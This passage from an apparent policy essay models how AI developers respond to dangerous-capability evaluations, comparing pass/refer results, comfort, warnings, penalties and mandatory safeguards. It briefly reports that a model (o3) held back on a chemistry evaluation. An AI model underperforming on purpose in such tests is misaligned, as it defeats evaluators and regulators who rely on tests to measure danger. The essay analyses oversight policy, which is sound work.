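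For this man, a bad result would confirm that he is ill, while a good result would leave some doubt. A test whose bad result was less certain would put him off even more, because it would also give bad news to some healthy people who would gain nothing practical from a clean result.

Chen proves that the more optimistic such a patient is at the start, the weaker the good news from the best test has to be, and that beyond some point no test will lead to treatment. With these numbers, a complete test works if the man thinks he has less than a 40% chance of being well. Between 40% and 60% he needs a reassuring test, and above 60% no test works.

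### Pass or refer

An AI test with a precise good result would report either "pass" or "refer". An outside evaluator would pass a model only if it was clearly harmless and refer every other model for safeguards or closer study, without telling the developer's leaders what the evaluation found.

It would be hard to give a model a reliable pass. If a model breaks into a well-defended system, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have held back, as o3 did on its chemistry test. Testers could confidently pass only models that were much too weak to be dangerous, and the leading developers build few such models.

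The vague result also would not necessarily make a frightened developer more willing to test. Suppose the developer that bears 68% of the harm knows that the background risk is dire, and one in 20 of the models that the evaluator refers is harmless. A test with the vague result is worth 0.793 to the developer, compared with 0.802 for a complete test and 0.812 for refusing to test. The developer would have released an untested model without safeguards anyway, so a pass would not change its decision. Chen's reassuring kind of test does slightly better, but leads to safeguards for only about 13% of hazardous models.

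A pass becomes useful to the developer if the law requires safeguards for every model that has not passed. But the developer would then also accept the complete test, and would prefer it, because no harmless model would be required to have safeguards. The regulator would therefore not need to make the result vague.

A vague result would also leave out information that matters for safety. The developer couldn't tell from "refer" whether the model can help with a virus or with a cyberattack, which call for different protections, or how close the model is to the next threshold. Without a score to compare with the last model's, the developer couldn't see how fast the danger is growing. And if 20 of the 80 models in a group like Schweizer and Szech's patients were harmless, developers might start to treat a referral as a false alarm.

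The evaluator could give the full results to the regulator and a few of the developer's engineers, and tell the company's leaders only "pass" or "refer". That might spare a frightened founder some distress, but it would also let a calculating one truthfully claim later that nobody had told him what the model could do. A company that wanted this arrangement should have to record who received the full results and give those people the authority to stop the release.

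### Choosing between persuasion and the other tools

The table compares the tools for the developer that dreads the result and bears 68% of the harm. The developer starts out 80% sure that the background risk is low, except in the rows with an honest warning or a redesigned test, where it learns beforehand that the risk is dire.

| What the regulator does | Hazardous models that get safeguards when the risk is dire |
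|---|---|
| Gives an honest warning only | None |
| Redesigns the test so that its good result is vague | 13% |
| Promises comfort after the test | 43% |
| Gives an honest warning and expects to impose a small penalty for not testing | All |
| Gives an honest warning after liability has raised the developer's share to 72% | All |
| Requires safeguards for any model that hasn't passed a complete test | All |

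The last three rows assume that the regulator or the courts can enforce the rules and that the test is accurate. If a company can secretly run a weak test, a legal duty may produce only a reassuring report. Auditors and the Commission's power to test models itself are therefore most useful alongside a duty. Only the last row would work for a developer that bears little of the harm, because neither better information nor a small penalty would make safeguards worth their cost to it.

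Persuasion works better where the law doesn't apply, such as to a model still in development in Europe or a kind of danger that no required test covers yet. A regulator can warn developers about a new method of attack within days, while a legislature may need years to write a good testing rule. An honest warning is also enough to persuade a developer to test if it bears most of the harm or its safeguards are cheap, and a warning doesn't force anyone to run a test that isn't worth its cost.

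The EU code already combines disclosure with a duty. When signatories list the risks that a model might pose, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office. If the Office disclosed that attackers were close to using AI against hospitals, for example, a signatory would have to consider that danger in its risk assessment. If it identified a systemic risk, it would then have to run evaluations for it, whether or not its leaders wanted to know the results.
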